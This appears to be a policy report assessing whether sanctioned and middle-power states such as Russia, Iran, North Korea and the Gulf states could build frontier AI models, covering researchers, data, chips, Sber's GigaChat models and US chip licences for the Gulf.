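A graduate can learn how a language model works from published papers. Knowing which small experiments predict full-scale results, or how to rescue a run that starts to go wrong after six weeks on thousands of chips, is harder to acquire and comes mainly from practice, which universities offer little chance to get. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies working alone produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95.

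Leicht argues that researchers who change employers take their methods with them, so the American laboratories can't keep secrets from one another for long. A recruit can tell a new laboratory which approach to try first and which costly experiments to skip.

Leicht expects this route to close, partly because laboratories are separating their teams and partly because employees have less need to share information as AI systems do more of the research. He offers no measurements of either trend, and Anthropic's growth suggests that the route is still open. At least four fifths of its staff joined after 2024, so the company has been teaching its methods to thousands of newcomers, any of whom could leave. However, few of them can have worked on several generations of models from start to finish. A state could piece the methods together by hiring from several teams, but this would cost more.

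DeepSeek is the best evidence that a newcomer doesn't have to hire from abroad. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to R1 held a foreign degree. A Hoover Institution report cited by Fortune (2026) looked at the larger group behind DeepSeek's five main papers and found that nearly all had studied or trained in China, though about a quarter had also studied in the United States. But DeepSeek could recruit in China, which has more leading AI researchers than any other country, and no middle power has a comparable pool.

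### Where researchers work and where they move

The Economist counted the lead authors of papers at the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which reprinted the chart, explains that each paper counts toward the country where its first author works. The table also shows a much broader count from Stanford HAI, which includes people who publish research, datasets or models.

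| State | NeurIPS lead authors, 2025 | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net movement per month, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,152 | Not covered | Not covered |
| United States | 1,810 | 220,520 | +26 |
| India | 28 | 50,460 | −17 |
| UAE | 28 | 3,090 | +2.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 10 | 3,430 | +3.1 |
| Russia | 10 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Iran | 6 | Not covered | Not covered |
| North Korea | None listed | Not covered | Not covered |

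India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran had 82 lead authors between them, fewer than Australia's 86.

India has one NeurIPS lead author for every 1,800 people in the broader count, compared with one for every 120 in the United States and one for every 110 in the UAE. Fewer than a fifth of the Indians in the broader count have doctorates, compared with 42 per cent of the Americans. Many are probably engineers who apply AI. They would be valuable for running and adapting models, but their number is weak evidence of whether India could train a frontier model.

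Many of India's best researchers work elsewhere. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that nearly all leading AI researchers with Indian first degrees went abroad in 2019, and that a fifth stayed in India in 2022. Indian scientists as a whole are much less likely to leave. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) found that about 28 per cent of those who began publishing in India later moved abroad, though only 27 per cent of them came back.

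These emigrants may be India's best source of experienced staff, but India would have to give them a reason to return. In China, the share of NeurIPS researchers with foreign graduate degrees who had gone home rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. They returned to well-funded laboratories and a strong job market. But 87 per cent of a sample of Chinese researchers working in the United States in 2019 were still there in 2025. Britain lost control of DeepMind, a world-class laboratory, when Google bought it in 2014. Chatham House blames higher pay for much of the later movement of British researchers to the United States.

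The Gulf states attract researchers, but in small numbers. The UAE gains about 31 a year, or 1 per cent of its total, a higher rate than America's. Some come from nearby. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (2025) quotes Kuwaiti university leaders who complain of a brain drain to Dubai. At 31 a year, the UAE would need a century to gather the staff Leicht wants, so a national program would have to find another way to recruit. Recruiting may be easier now, since America's net gain has fallen from 325 people a month in 2022 to 26.

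For Russia and Iran, the conference figures are a minimum. The Economist warns that NeurIPS misses people in secretive American laboratories, and it would miss people in a military laboratory too. The surveys also reveal little about emigrants who might return. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the usual method, which treats the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. This method does not measure loyalty or willingness to move, and no survey counts the people who have managed a large training run. Many of them would face prosecution at home if they went to work for a state under sanctions. North Korea's overseas IT workers might gain some experience in foreign companies, but probably not in managing training runs of that size.

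### Whether AI agents could replace the missing staff

Leicht expects AI agents to outnumber people at frontier laboratories by 2027. In September 2026 Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

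Anthropic published its figures to attract investors, and the amount of code is a poor measure of research. OpenAI doubts that overall progress will speed up as much as such metrics do. Its staff still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and a new laboratory would most lack people who can do that well. Both companies kept hiring as their agents improved. Some of the new staff work in sales, but the hiring is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents already make experienced researchers unnecessary.

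An outsider may not get the best agents. According to Leicht, Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models. It has a commercial reason to do so. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company's main plan is to have its models build better models, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The US government could also cut off access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when it did so in June, foreign customers had no contractual remedy.

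Leicht proposes signing a large contract with a willing American company before Washington takes the project seriously, and perhaps running the agents on the coalition's own chips. Russia and Iran could not sign such a contract, but they might get some access by stealth. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, which would be $1.7–2.3 billion of its revenue for the first nine months. Mint thinks this probably includes laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers, but nobody has published a breakdown.

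A state could use open-weight agents without anyone's permission, but they are about four months behind the best models on sale, and further behind any that the leading companies use internally before release. The state would also have to run them on its own chips, which it needs for training and experiments. This would suit the UAE, which can pay for more computing power if Washington allows it, but Russia and Iran would ease their shortage of researchers only by worsening their shortage of chips.

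### What data a state can buy or make

Developers begin by training a model on trillions of words, mostly from the web. Anyone can collect public web pages, and the nonprofit Common Crawl gives away a huge archive of them. Leading developers are running short of new text, and Stanford HAI cites an Epoch AI projection that developers could use up the supply of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. For a state starting late, choosing which pages to keep is the more immediate problem.

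Careful selection of training data can partly make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI considers Olmo 3.1, a model from the American nonprofit Ai2, comparable to Grok 4 on several tests, although it has only about a ninetieth as many weights. That comparison is generous to Olmo, since Stanford HAI's chart of results on a school mathematics competition shows Olmo 3 scoring 78 per cent and Grok 4 scoring 93. But Ai2 publishes its training data and methods, so any state can start from them.

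Licensed text is affordable too. The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to license its articles to Amazon for $20–25 million a year, according to The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's settlement that year with authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries cost $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. A government could exempt its laboratory from domestic copyright law and order broadcasters, courts and ministries to hand over their archives. These archives would be especially useful for Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers but accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl. Such material teaches a model the language and the country's affairs, but does little to improve its programming or mathematics.

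For those skills, developers pay experts to write examples and grade answers. Mercor, an American company that supplies such experts, paid its contractors about $85 an hour on average in 2025, so 100,000 hours would cost $8.5 million in pay. A sanctioned state could not use Mercor, but Russia and Iran, like India, have many mathematicians and programmers who would work for less.

The newest kind of data is the practice environment, software that sets a task and checks the result. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. People in the industry told Epoch AI in early 2026 that one task typically costs $200 to $2,000, so 10,000 tasks would cost $2–20 million. Leading AI companies spend far more. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments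 in the following year.

Environments are of little use without a capable model to train in them. A model that solves a task once in a thousand tries has only a 1.6 per cent chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts, so it almost never learns anything. If it succeeds one time in five, the chance is 97 per cent. A state could avoid this problem by starting from an open-weight model.

A strong model can also generate training data. Stanford HAI finds that such data works well in the later stages of training, but sees no firm evidence that it can replace human text in the first stage. Mixing the two can make the first stage five to ten times faster, but doesn't make the final model better. A state could use an open-weight model for this, or distil a closed one.

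Records of how people use a model are much harder to replace. They show where it fails at real work, and a developer collects them only if many people choose its product. Chatham House notes that many middle powers lack a large enough user base, and that even Indonesia, with over 280 million people, has limited capacity to adopt AI. A government could make its civil servants use the national model, but they would give it a narrower range of tasks than the public gives ChatGPT.

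Experienced researchers are still harder to get than data. A follower could buy or commission a useful dataset for tens of millions of dollars, much less than the estimated $370 million for a final training run that matches Grok 4 a year later. Researchers cost far more than the data and can refuse to come. The Gulf states could pay enough to attract some of them, and India could appeal to its emigrants, but Russia and Iran would have to rely mostly on people who have never trained a model at that scale.

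## How Russia, Iran and North Korea have fared under sanctions

Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot legally buy advanced AI chips from the United States or its allies, but all three have still worked on AI. Russia has trained large language models from scratch and released several of them for free. Iranian developers have mostly adapted foreign models, and North Korea is known for small research projects.

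Russia, Iran and North Korea offer the closest available test of how exclusion affects AI development, but other problems make its effect hard to isolate. Russia lost its chip imports in the same year that it began the full-scale war in Ukraine, which has used up money and driven programmers abroad. Iran and North Korea had small budgets and few foreign partners long before anyone restricted AI chips, and Iran fought a war with the United States and Israel this year. In all three countries, the rulers can also seize successful companies from their owners.

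In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) blames politics more than anything else for Russia's weak position in AI. He recalls a 2016 Sberbank conference panel where Loren Graham of MIT said that Russia had long been good at developing technologies but bad at selling them, because it had weak property rights, no political competition and no independent courts. The chip controls came six years later, so they cannot explain the problem Graham described.

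Kiselev's Iranian example supports the same conclusion. In the 2010s, sanctions kept foreign companies out, and local versions of Amazon and Uber grew quickly until members of the elite seized them. But a shopping site needs no restricted hardware, so the example is better evidence about software companies than about training large models.

Political control is probably especially damaging to AI research. The economist Vladislav Inozemtsev, quoted in Digi24's *De la primul om în spațiu la regres tehnologic*, says Russian companies are afraid to invest in new technology because a failed project with state support can lead to charges of bribery or embezzlement. The companies that Denain and Wu studied used most of their research computing for experiments and unreleased models, which a prosecutor could easily describe as waste.

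### GigaChat and Yandex's models

Sberbank, or Sber, develops the GigaChat models. *GigaChat Family* (2025) introduced them as the first models designed specifically for Russian with a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only part of the model for each word. In November 2025 Sber released a much larger model with 702 billion weights, 36 billion of them active at a time. In its notes to *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview*, Sber calls the model "inspired by DeepSeek V3", which has 671 billion weights, but says it trained the model from scratch on its own data.

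The claim is believable. DeepSeek published its architecture, so anyone can follow the design without copying the weights. The next large model, described in Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, has 432 billion weights and a different arrangement of layers, so Sber could not simply have loaded DeepSeek's weights into it. Sber also published checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, which outsiders can use to check how it developed.

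"From scratch" describes GigaChat's weights, but not necessarily its training data. According to Sber's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, that data included about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text, and Sber does not name the models that generated it. If some were foreign, GigaChat was partly distilled from them.

Yandex, by contrast, has moved from training its own large model to building on a Chinese one. It trained YaLM, which has 100 billion weights, from scratch on 800 Nvidia A100s and released it in June 2022. Yandex says it began YandexGPT 5 Pro in early 2025 from the weights of Qwen 2.5, a 32-billion-weight open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further. It trained only the smaller YandexGPT 5 Lite, with 8 billion weights, from scratch.

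Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, told Reuters that Russia needs at least two or three original models for public services, health care and education, and that retrained foreign ones will not do (summarised in vc.ru's *Зампред «Сбера» Александр Ведяхин*, 2025). GigaChat is Russia's clearest example of an original model at the largest sizes.

### How good the Russian models are

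On the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best Russian model ranked 25th in late 2025, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. These models should do best in Russian. The ranking predates GigaChat's 2026 versions, whose published scores come mainly from Sber.

| GigaChat model | Chinese model used for comparison | Sber's scores, GigaChat first |
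|---|---|---|
| 3 Ultra Preview, November 2025 | DeepSeek V3, version of March 2025 | 60 and 65, average of 11 tests |
| 3.1 Ultra, 2026 | DeepSeek V3, version of March 2025 | 67 and 65, average of the same tests |
| 3.5 Ultra, 2026 | DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | 60 and 61, average of 15 tests |
| 4, November 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 2026 | 87 and 87, general tasks only |

On these figures, GigaChat went from about a year behind DeepSeek to roughly level with one of DeepSeek's smaller current models. But Sber chose the tests and the models to compare against. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it reported 43 per cent for GigaChat 3.5 and 45 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2, which it ran without letting it reason first. DeepSeek reports 73 per cent for the same model when it does reason first. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line, DeepSeek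 scored 29 per cent even without reasoning first, while GigaChat scored 13 per cent.

Sber (2026) says that GigaChat 4 beats Mistral Large 4, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5.3 at programming. That list leaves out the two DeepSeek models in the same comparison, which presumably did better, and Sber gives no scores for closed American models. Sber presents the ability to carry out long tasks with software tools as GigaChat 4's main advance, but concedes that leading foreign models could already do this.

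Earlier claims are a reason for some caution. In November 2025 Vedyakhin said the GigaChat 3 preview was on a level with GPT-5. Sber later reported in its own notes that the preview solved 13 per cent of the problems on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while OpenAI had reported about 95 per cent for GPT-5 on the 2025 edition.

Russian companies often prefer American and Chinese models to domestic ones, according to a New York Times report relayed in Glavcom's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that Russian officials do too, and that the technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned a presidential council in December 2025 that they would leak state secrets by using foreign models. Few people abroad have tried Russian models. The page for GigaChat 3.5 on Hugging Face, the main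 site for sharing models, showed 1,308 downloads in a month.

### What chips Russia has

SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, a software listing and a fairly weak source, reports that the model was trained on 14 trillion tokens. Training a language model takes about six operations per active weight per token, which gives a total of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this model. That is three quarters of the figure for DeepSeek-R1 and less than a hundredth of that for Grok 4. At $2 per chip-hour, the final run would have cost about $7 million.

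| Evidence | H100-equivalents | Known or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex's three supercomputers, before the October strikes | About 1,200 | Known from specifications |
| Sber's supercomputers, Christofari and Christofari Neo | About 400 | Known from specifications |
| Chips used to train GigaChat 3 Ultra | 1,600 for three months, or 800 for six | Inferred from the model's size |
| All AI equipment in Russia | 50,000–140,000 | Inferred from an industry estimate of power use |

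The estimate in the last row is probably far too high. It assumes that all 150–200 megawatts go to A100- or H100-class chips, but much of this equipment may be older or do simpler work such as facial recognition.

Sber must also have chips that it has not announced. Its two listed machines would have needed almost a year to train GigaChat 3 Ultra, running nothing else. Sber says it trained GigaChat 3.5 entirely in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. No Nvidia chip on sale before the invasion of February 2022 has circuits for FP8. And when the GigaChat team submitted version 3.1 to MERA, a Russian set of benchmarks, it listed the test hardware as 32 H100s, which first reached customers in late 2022.

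Sber therefore either has some newer chips or rents them abroad. This qualifies Bryanski's Reuters report *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*, which says Russia built the supercomputers it uses for training before the war. The newer chips could number a few hundred or many thousands. Russia's recorded imports of graphics processors and related chips were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the war, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, but that figure misses some shipments through third countries.

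Russia has fallen further behind in the size of its training runs. Yandex's YaLM used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years earlier. Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra used slightly more than Google's PaLM, released three and a half years earlier. Two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, and the war could explain the change as easily as the sanctions. Sber's test scores have still improved, because its engineers could use methods that others had published in the meantime.

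A training run the size of GigaChat 3's should eventually be enough to match Grok 4, if the computing needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling. That would happen in 2030 if the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, in mid-2027 if it falls by a factor of 16, and in October 2026 if it falls by a factor of 60. If independent testers found that GigaChat 4 matched Grok 4, and Sber disclosed how much computing was used to train it, the result would help settle which rate is right.

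### Money and Chinese chips

In 2024, Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. The investor Stepan Gershuni told The New York Times that building a serious competitor would cost several billion dollars or even tens of billions. He said Russian business does not have that kind of money and the government seems to spend its money elsewhere (UNIAN's *Війна в Україні фактично "ховає" великі амбіції Росії у сфері ШІ* (2026)).

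He is right about most companies, but Sber made a profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles (some $17 billion) in 2024. It could pay for a follower's program if its owners agreed and it could buy the chips. The government owns half of the bank plus one share, so Sber's AI budget is in effect partly state spending, which makes Russia's total public spending on AI hard to calculate. Tom's Hardware reports that in January 2026 Sber paid 27 billion roubles ($356 million) for 41.9 per cent of Element, the electronics producer. The same sum would have bought about 7,000 H100s at smugglers' prices. Element makes no AI chips, and Russia's plan for domestic production stops at 65 nanometers.

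President Vladimir Putin seems uneasy about the cost. On 26 November 2026 he said at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference in Moscow, that the most advanced models were becoming increasingly expensive, that their commercial success was "most likely not guaranteed" and that banks lending to such projects were taking a risk (Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026)). He would be unlikely to say this if he were preparing to spend $125 billion a year.

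German Gref, Sber's chief executive, went to China in May 2026 to ask for its most advanced chips. A source who knew of the discussions told Bryanski they were inconclusive. Huawei's Ascend 950 series was the most likely candidate. Tom's Hardware reports that such a chip takes about eight months to manufacture and that many come out faulty. Huawei did not expect to ship the training version until the last quarter of the year.

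Sber did not need a large share of Huawei's production. One per cent of the 2026 output that Epoch AI expects would be 8,800 H100-equivalents, more than five times the capacity of all the supercomputers listed above. Beijing could have spared that many as a favour to an ally, and Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration on closer cooperation in AI during the same visit. If the talks did fail, a shortage of chips is only part of the reason, and China may also have feared American penalties or seen little to gain.

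Some Russians are also uneasy about relying too heavily on Chinese technology, according to Mint's *Russia’s AI ambitions marred by Ukraine war, labour shortage, western sanctions*, which relays The New York Times. The Russian company Rubytech announced in August that Russian models ran stably on Chinese processors (CNews' *Группа Rubytech протестировала российские LLM на китайских GPU* (2026)). But Rubytech sells such systems, and it tested models that were already trained. Training is harder, as DeepSeek's failed attempt on Huawei's chips showed.

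### Kazakhstan as a way round

Kazakhstan can still buy from Nvidia. In October 2026 Freedom Holding, a large financial company there, said it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for a planned $2 billion computing center. At eight chips per server, 300 servers would hold 2,400 chips, equivalent to about 6,000 H100s. That would be enough to repeat GigaChat 3 Ultra's training in less than a month.

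A month later, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, visited Moscow and told Putin that Sber and Yandex were welcome in his country. After the drone strikes, Putin had signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centers abroad with the security services' permission. Neither Sber nor Yandex has said whether it will use them. No public evidence links Freedom's order to Russia, and Freedom's founder, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties there.

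Washington would have ways to object. Kazakhstan has signed Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI and supply chains, and has also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. It is the only Pax Silica signatory that belongs to both, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Kazakhstan depends on good relations with both the United States and China, so it has reason not to be caught supplying Russia. The November rule on foreign data centers also covers those that serve Russian companies, though a cluster just below the rule's limit could repeat GigaChat 3's training in about six months.

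### What Moscow now means by sovereignty

Russia's first federal AI law took effect on 1 September 2026. It covers models with at least a billion weights and creates two favoured categories. Detailed rules are due in March 2027. A "sovereign" model must remain under a Russian developer's control throughout its life and be fully reproducible. A "national" model may include foreign components with open licences. Both must store data and process user requests in Russian-owned data centers inside Russia, and pass a check for compliance with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

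The second category accommodates the many Russian AI systems that will have foreign parts. According to Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), the oil company Rosneft had called it technically impossible to require that only domestic companies develop and train models, and that they use Russian data sets. The location requirement appears to cover running a model but not training it, so a company might train in Kazakhstan and serve its users from Russia.

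Officials have lowered their claims as well. In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. At AI Journey he said that even the latest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, though Russia would keep "betting on sovereign foundation models" (TASS's *IN BRIEF*). He complained of shortages of electricity, grid capacity and components, and said he feared that someone abroad might press a button and make everything stop.

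At the same conference, Gref claimed that the new GigaChat was approaching leading Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, after acknowledging that Russia lags noticeably behind the United States and China (Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026)). Vedyakhin had said in 2025 that the gap would probably grow. In June 2026 he told Reuters that the systems Sber hoped to sell in Africa, Asia and Latin America might at first be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but would cost less. Sber is thus planning to supply second-rank models to governments that want their own, and Russia has roughly the resources to do this.

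### Iran

Iran's Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution approved a national AI plan in 2024 that aims to make the country one of the world's ten leading AI states. In March 2025 the government showed a prototype of a national AI platform, built on open-source software and intended to keep working if Iran lost its connection to the internet. Offline operation is a practical requirement because the government itself shuts down the internet during protests.

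The best-documented Iranian models are adapted from American ones. Researchers at the University of Tehran built PersianMind (2024) from Meta's Llama 2 by adding 10,000 Persian tokens to its vocabulary and training it on nearly 2 billion tokens of Persian text. The model has 7 billion weights, so this training took at most about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Part AI, a research center in Tehran, made its model Dorna by adapting the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Adapting a model can produce a useful Persian assistant, but most of the assistant's ability comes from the original model.

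Amirkabir University unveiled Iran's best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, in 2021 with a speed of 0.56 petaflops. Between 8 and 17 H100s would match it at the high-precision arithmetic normally used to rank supercomputers. Iran could own far more computing power without outsiders knowing, since a few thousand smuggled chips would fit in one ordinary building. The earlier figure of 12,000 H100-equivalents was scaled from China's by GDP and is not evidence that Iran has any such chips.

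The effects of the 2026 war on Iranian AI also have to be inferred. Bombing probably destroyed few AI chips, because Iran had few. The loss of electricity, export income and engineers who could find work elsewhere would have mattered more. Training also requires gathering chips in one large cluster, which would be risky for Iran, whose chips are scarce, while the press is reporting American and Israeli plans for new strikes.

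### North Korea

North Korea founded an AI research institute in 2013. Hyuk Kim, writing for the website 38 North in 2024, surveyed the country's published research and found work on recognising faces behind masks, nuclear reactor safety and battlefield simulation. Some North Korean authors had worked with colleagues in China. These projects need a few graphics cards at most, and South Korean analysts have reported finding Nvidia gaming cards in the North's research. Papers are weak evidence about secret programs, but a state training large models would need engineers experienced with large clusters, and the published work shows no sign of them.

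Money is less of an obstacle for North Korea than the size of its economy suggests. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in 2025, three quarters of it in a single theft from the exchange Bybit. UN experts have estimated that North Koreans working remotely for foreign technology companies under false names bring in another $250–600 million a year.

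At $50,000 each, $2 billion would buy 40,000 H100s. They would need 56 megawatts, about 2 per cent of North Korea's electricity, and in 100 days could train a model as capable as Grok 4, about a year and seven months late at a factor of three. This is only what North Korea could afford, and there is no public sign of such a purchase. The thieves lose part of the money in laundering, and the government needs hard currency for missiles, fuel and imports for the elite. An order for 40,000 chips would also be more than three times as large as China's third-largest alleged smuggling case.

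North Korea's remote workers show that a country can benefit from AI more cheaply than by building its own. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of them were using Claude to pass job interviews and then do work they could not have done alone. They can do this with an account under a false name, so North Korea does not need any chips for it.

### The nuclear precedent

Outsiders have often underestimated states that wanted nuclear weapons. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, an American intelligence report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Pakistan and North Korea later built weapons despite poverty and export controls. People who doubt that sanctioned states can build frontier AI could be making the same mistake. Vedyakhin compares AI to "a nuclear project" and says the countries with their own models are forming a new nuclear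 club of seven members, including Russia.

| | North Korea's bomb | Matching the AI frontier | Reaching a fixed AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.1–3.2 billion in all, by South Korean estimates | About $125 billion a year in Leicht's plan | $0.1–4 billion for a cluster to match Grok 4 a year late |
| Main equipment | A small reactor or centrifuges | Millions of advanced chips | Thousands to tens of thousands of chips |
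| Can the state make it? | Yes, with some imported parts | No | No |
| Does the target move? | Hardly, since 1945 | Every few months | No |

North Korea could build its own equipment for making plutonium. Its reactor at Yongbyon uses an old British design and runs on natural uranium, so it needs no enriched fuel from abroad. The reactor started up in 1986 and makes roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, about enough for one simple bomb. A sanctioned state has no comparable way to make Nvidia's H100 AI chip, and a chip from 1986 would be useless for frontier AI today.

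North Korea's nuclear program offers almost no support for the idea that sanctioned states could match the AI frontier, because a nuclear weapon is useful even if it is developed decades late. North Korea first tested one in 2006, 61 years after the United States. The yield was under a kiloton, but the test was enough to change how other governments treated the country. A language model about five years behind the leaders would change very little.

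Determined states did not always succeed either. Libya bought centrifuge parts from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, and inspectors found many of them still in their crates after Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that successful nuclear projects took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about seventeen if they began later, and that most of the later projects failed. He blamed rulers who interfered with their scientists. This supports Kiselev's argument, though Hymans studied reactors and centrifuges rather than AI.

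The nuclear precedent is more relevant when a state wants one fixed capability. In that case, AI is easier than a bomb in one respect, because the computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while a simple plutonium bomb takes about as much plutonium as it did in 1945. The chips still have to come from abroad, but a state that is willing to wait needs fewer of them. The training run for GigaChat 3 was already small enough that Sber could complete it after more than three years of sanctions.

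## How the Gulf states have fared with licensed American chips

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have savings, electricity and empty land, and since late 2025 they have also had American licences to buy advanced chips. So far they have mostly used these advantages to build data centers for American customers, and the models they have trained themselves are small. This suggests that money and energy are not enough to build frontier AI.

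### The agreements

*Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that the whole Gulf had about 1 gigawatt of data centers installed or under construction at the end of 2024, mostly for ordinary cloud computing. Two companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, have led the expansion since then. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain in May 2025.

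Microsoft partnered with G42 in 2024, investing $1.5 billion. Larger agreements followed in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf. The UAE would host a campus of up to 5 gigawatts, beginning with Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

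Reuters reported that the draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips each year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Even G42's share may not serve the UAE's own laboratories. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* concludes that G42 probably owns the chips at that site and that OpenAI will use them.

Saudi Arabia has a similar arrangement. Amazon plans to install and run up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, and xAI is working with Humain on a site of more than 500 megawatts, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. In October 2026 Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia equipment, 50 megawatts of which will go to an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

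### Licences, deliveries and conditions

The licences cover far fewer chips than were announced. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of capacity takes roughly 500,000 such chips, so each licence would fill about 70 megawatts. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE therefore need more licences, either for G42 or for its American partners.

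| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed company | G42 | Humain |
| Ambition | A 5-gigawatt campus | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in three years |
| Licence of November 2025 | 35,000 chips | 35,000 chips |
| First delivery announced | May 2026, quantity not public | Late 2025, quantity not public |
| American users | OpenAI, Microsoft | Amazon, xAI, Luma AI |

American companies also have their own licences. The first licences after the May agreements, reported in October 2025, were for American customers in the UAE, according to AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*. A month later, Microsoft said it had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country and had permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The combined total would match about 26,000 of Nvidia's newer H100s.

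The conditions attached to G42's and Humain's licences are mostly secret. The Commerce Department mentions only "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Bloomberg that his company had introduced safeguards against diverting the chips and unauthorised remote access (relayed in Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*). The UAE calls the arrangement a Regulated Technology Environment and says the two governments oversee it jointly, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). Researchers who toured a G42 data center for CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* found no reason to doubt that its security matched ordinary American commercial standards. Those standards are designed to keep out thieves and hackers, and would offer little protection against the government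 of the country where the data center is located.

Washington has since issued a rule that greatly loosens its controls on AI chips for the Gulf, but infighting and opaque deals have repeatedly delayed exports, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

### What stands in the desert

In February 2026 Xiao promised to add 200 to 500 megawatts of capacity every quarter from the summer (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors*). In mid-November Epoch AI still counted none of Stargate UAE as running. It expected the first 200 megawatts, with computing power equal to 253,000 H100s, in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028. These dates are uncertain because the newest satellite image used to estimate them is a year old, and a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman is more than a year late.

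Everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). That gigawatt alone would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers use now. To power it, the UAE is building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should supply a steady gigawatt from 2027, and a gas plant of the same size at Al Dhafra specifically for data centers. State-backed bodies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, so projects do not have to wait years in a queue.

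The war with Iran has made the campus less attractive. The Straits Times reports that officials now want to spread the later phases over several sites, with some buildings underground and air defences around them. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

By the end of August 2026, Humain was at least serving customers with systems built with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

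### Falcon, K2 and ALLaM

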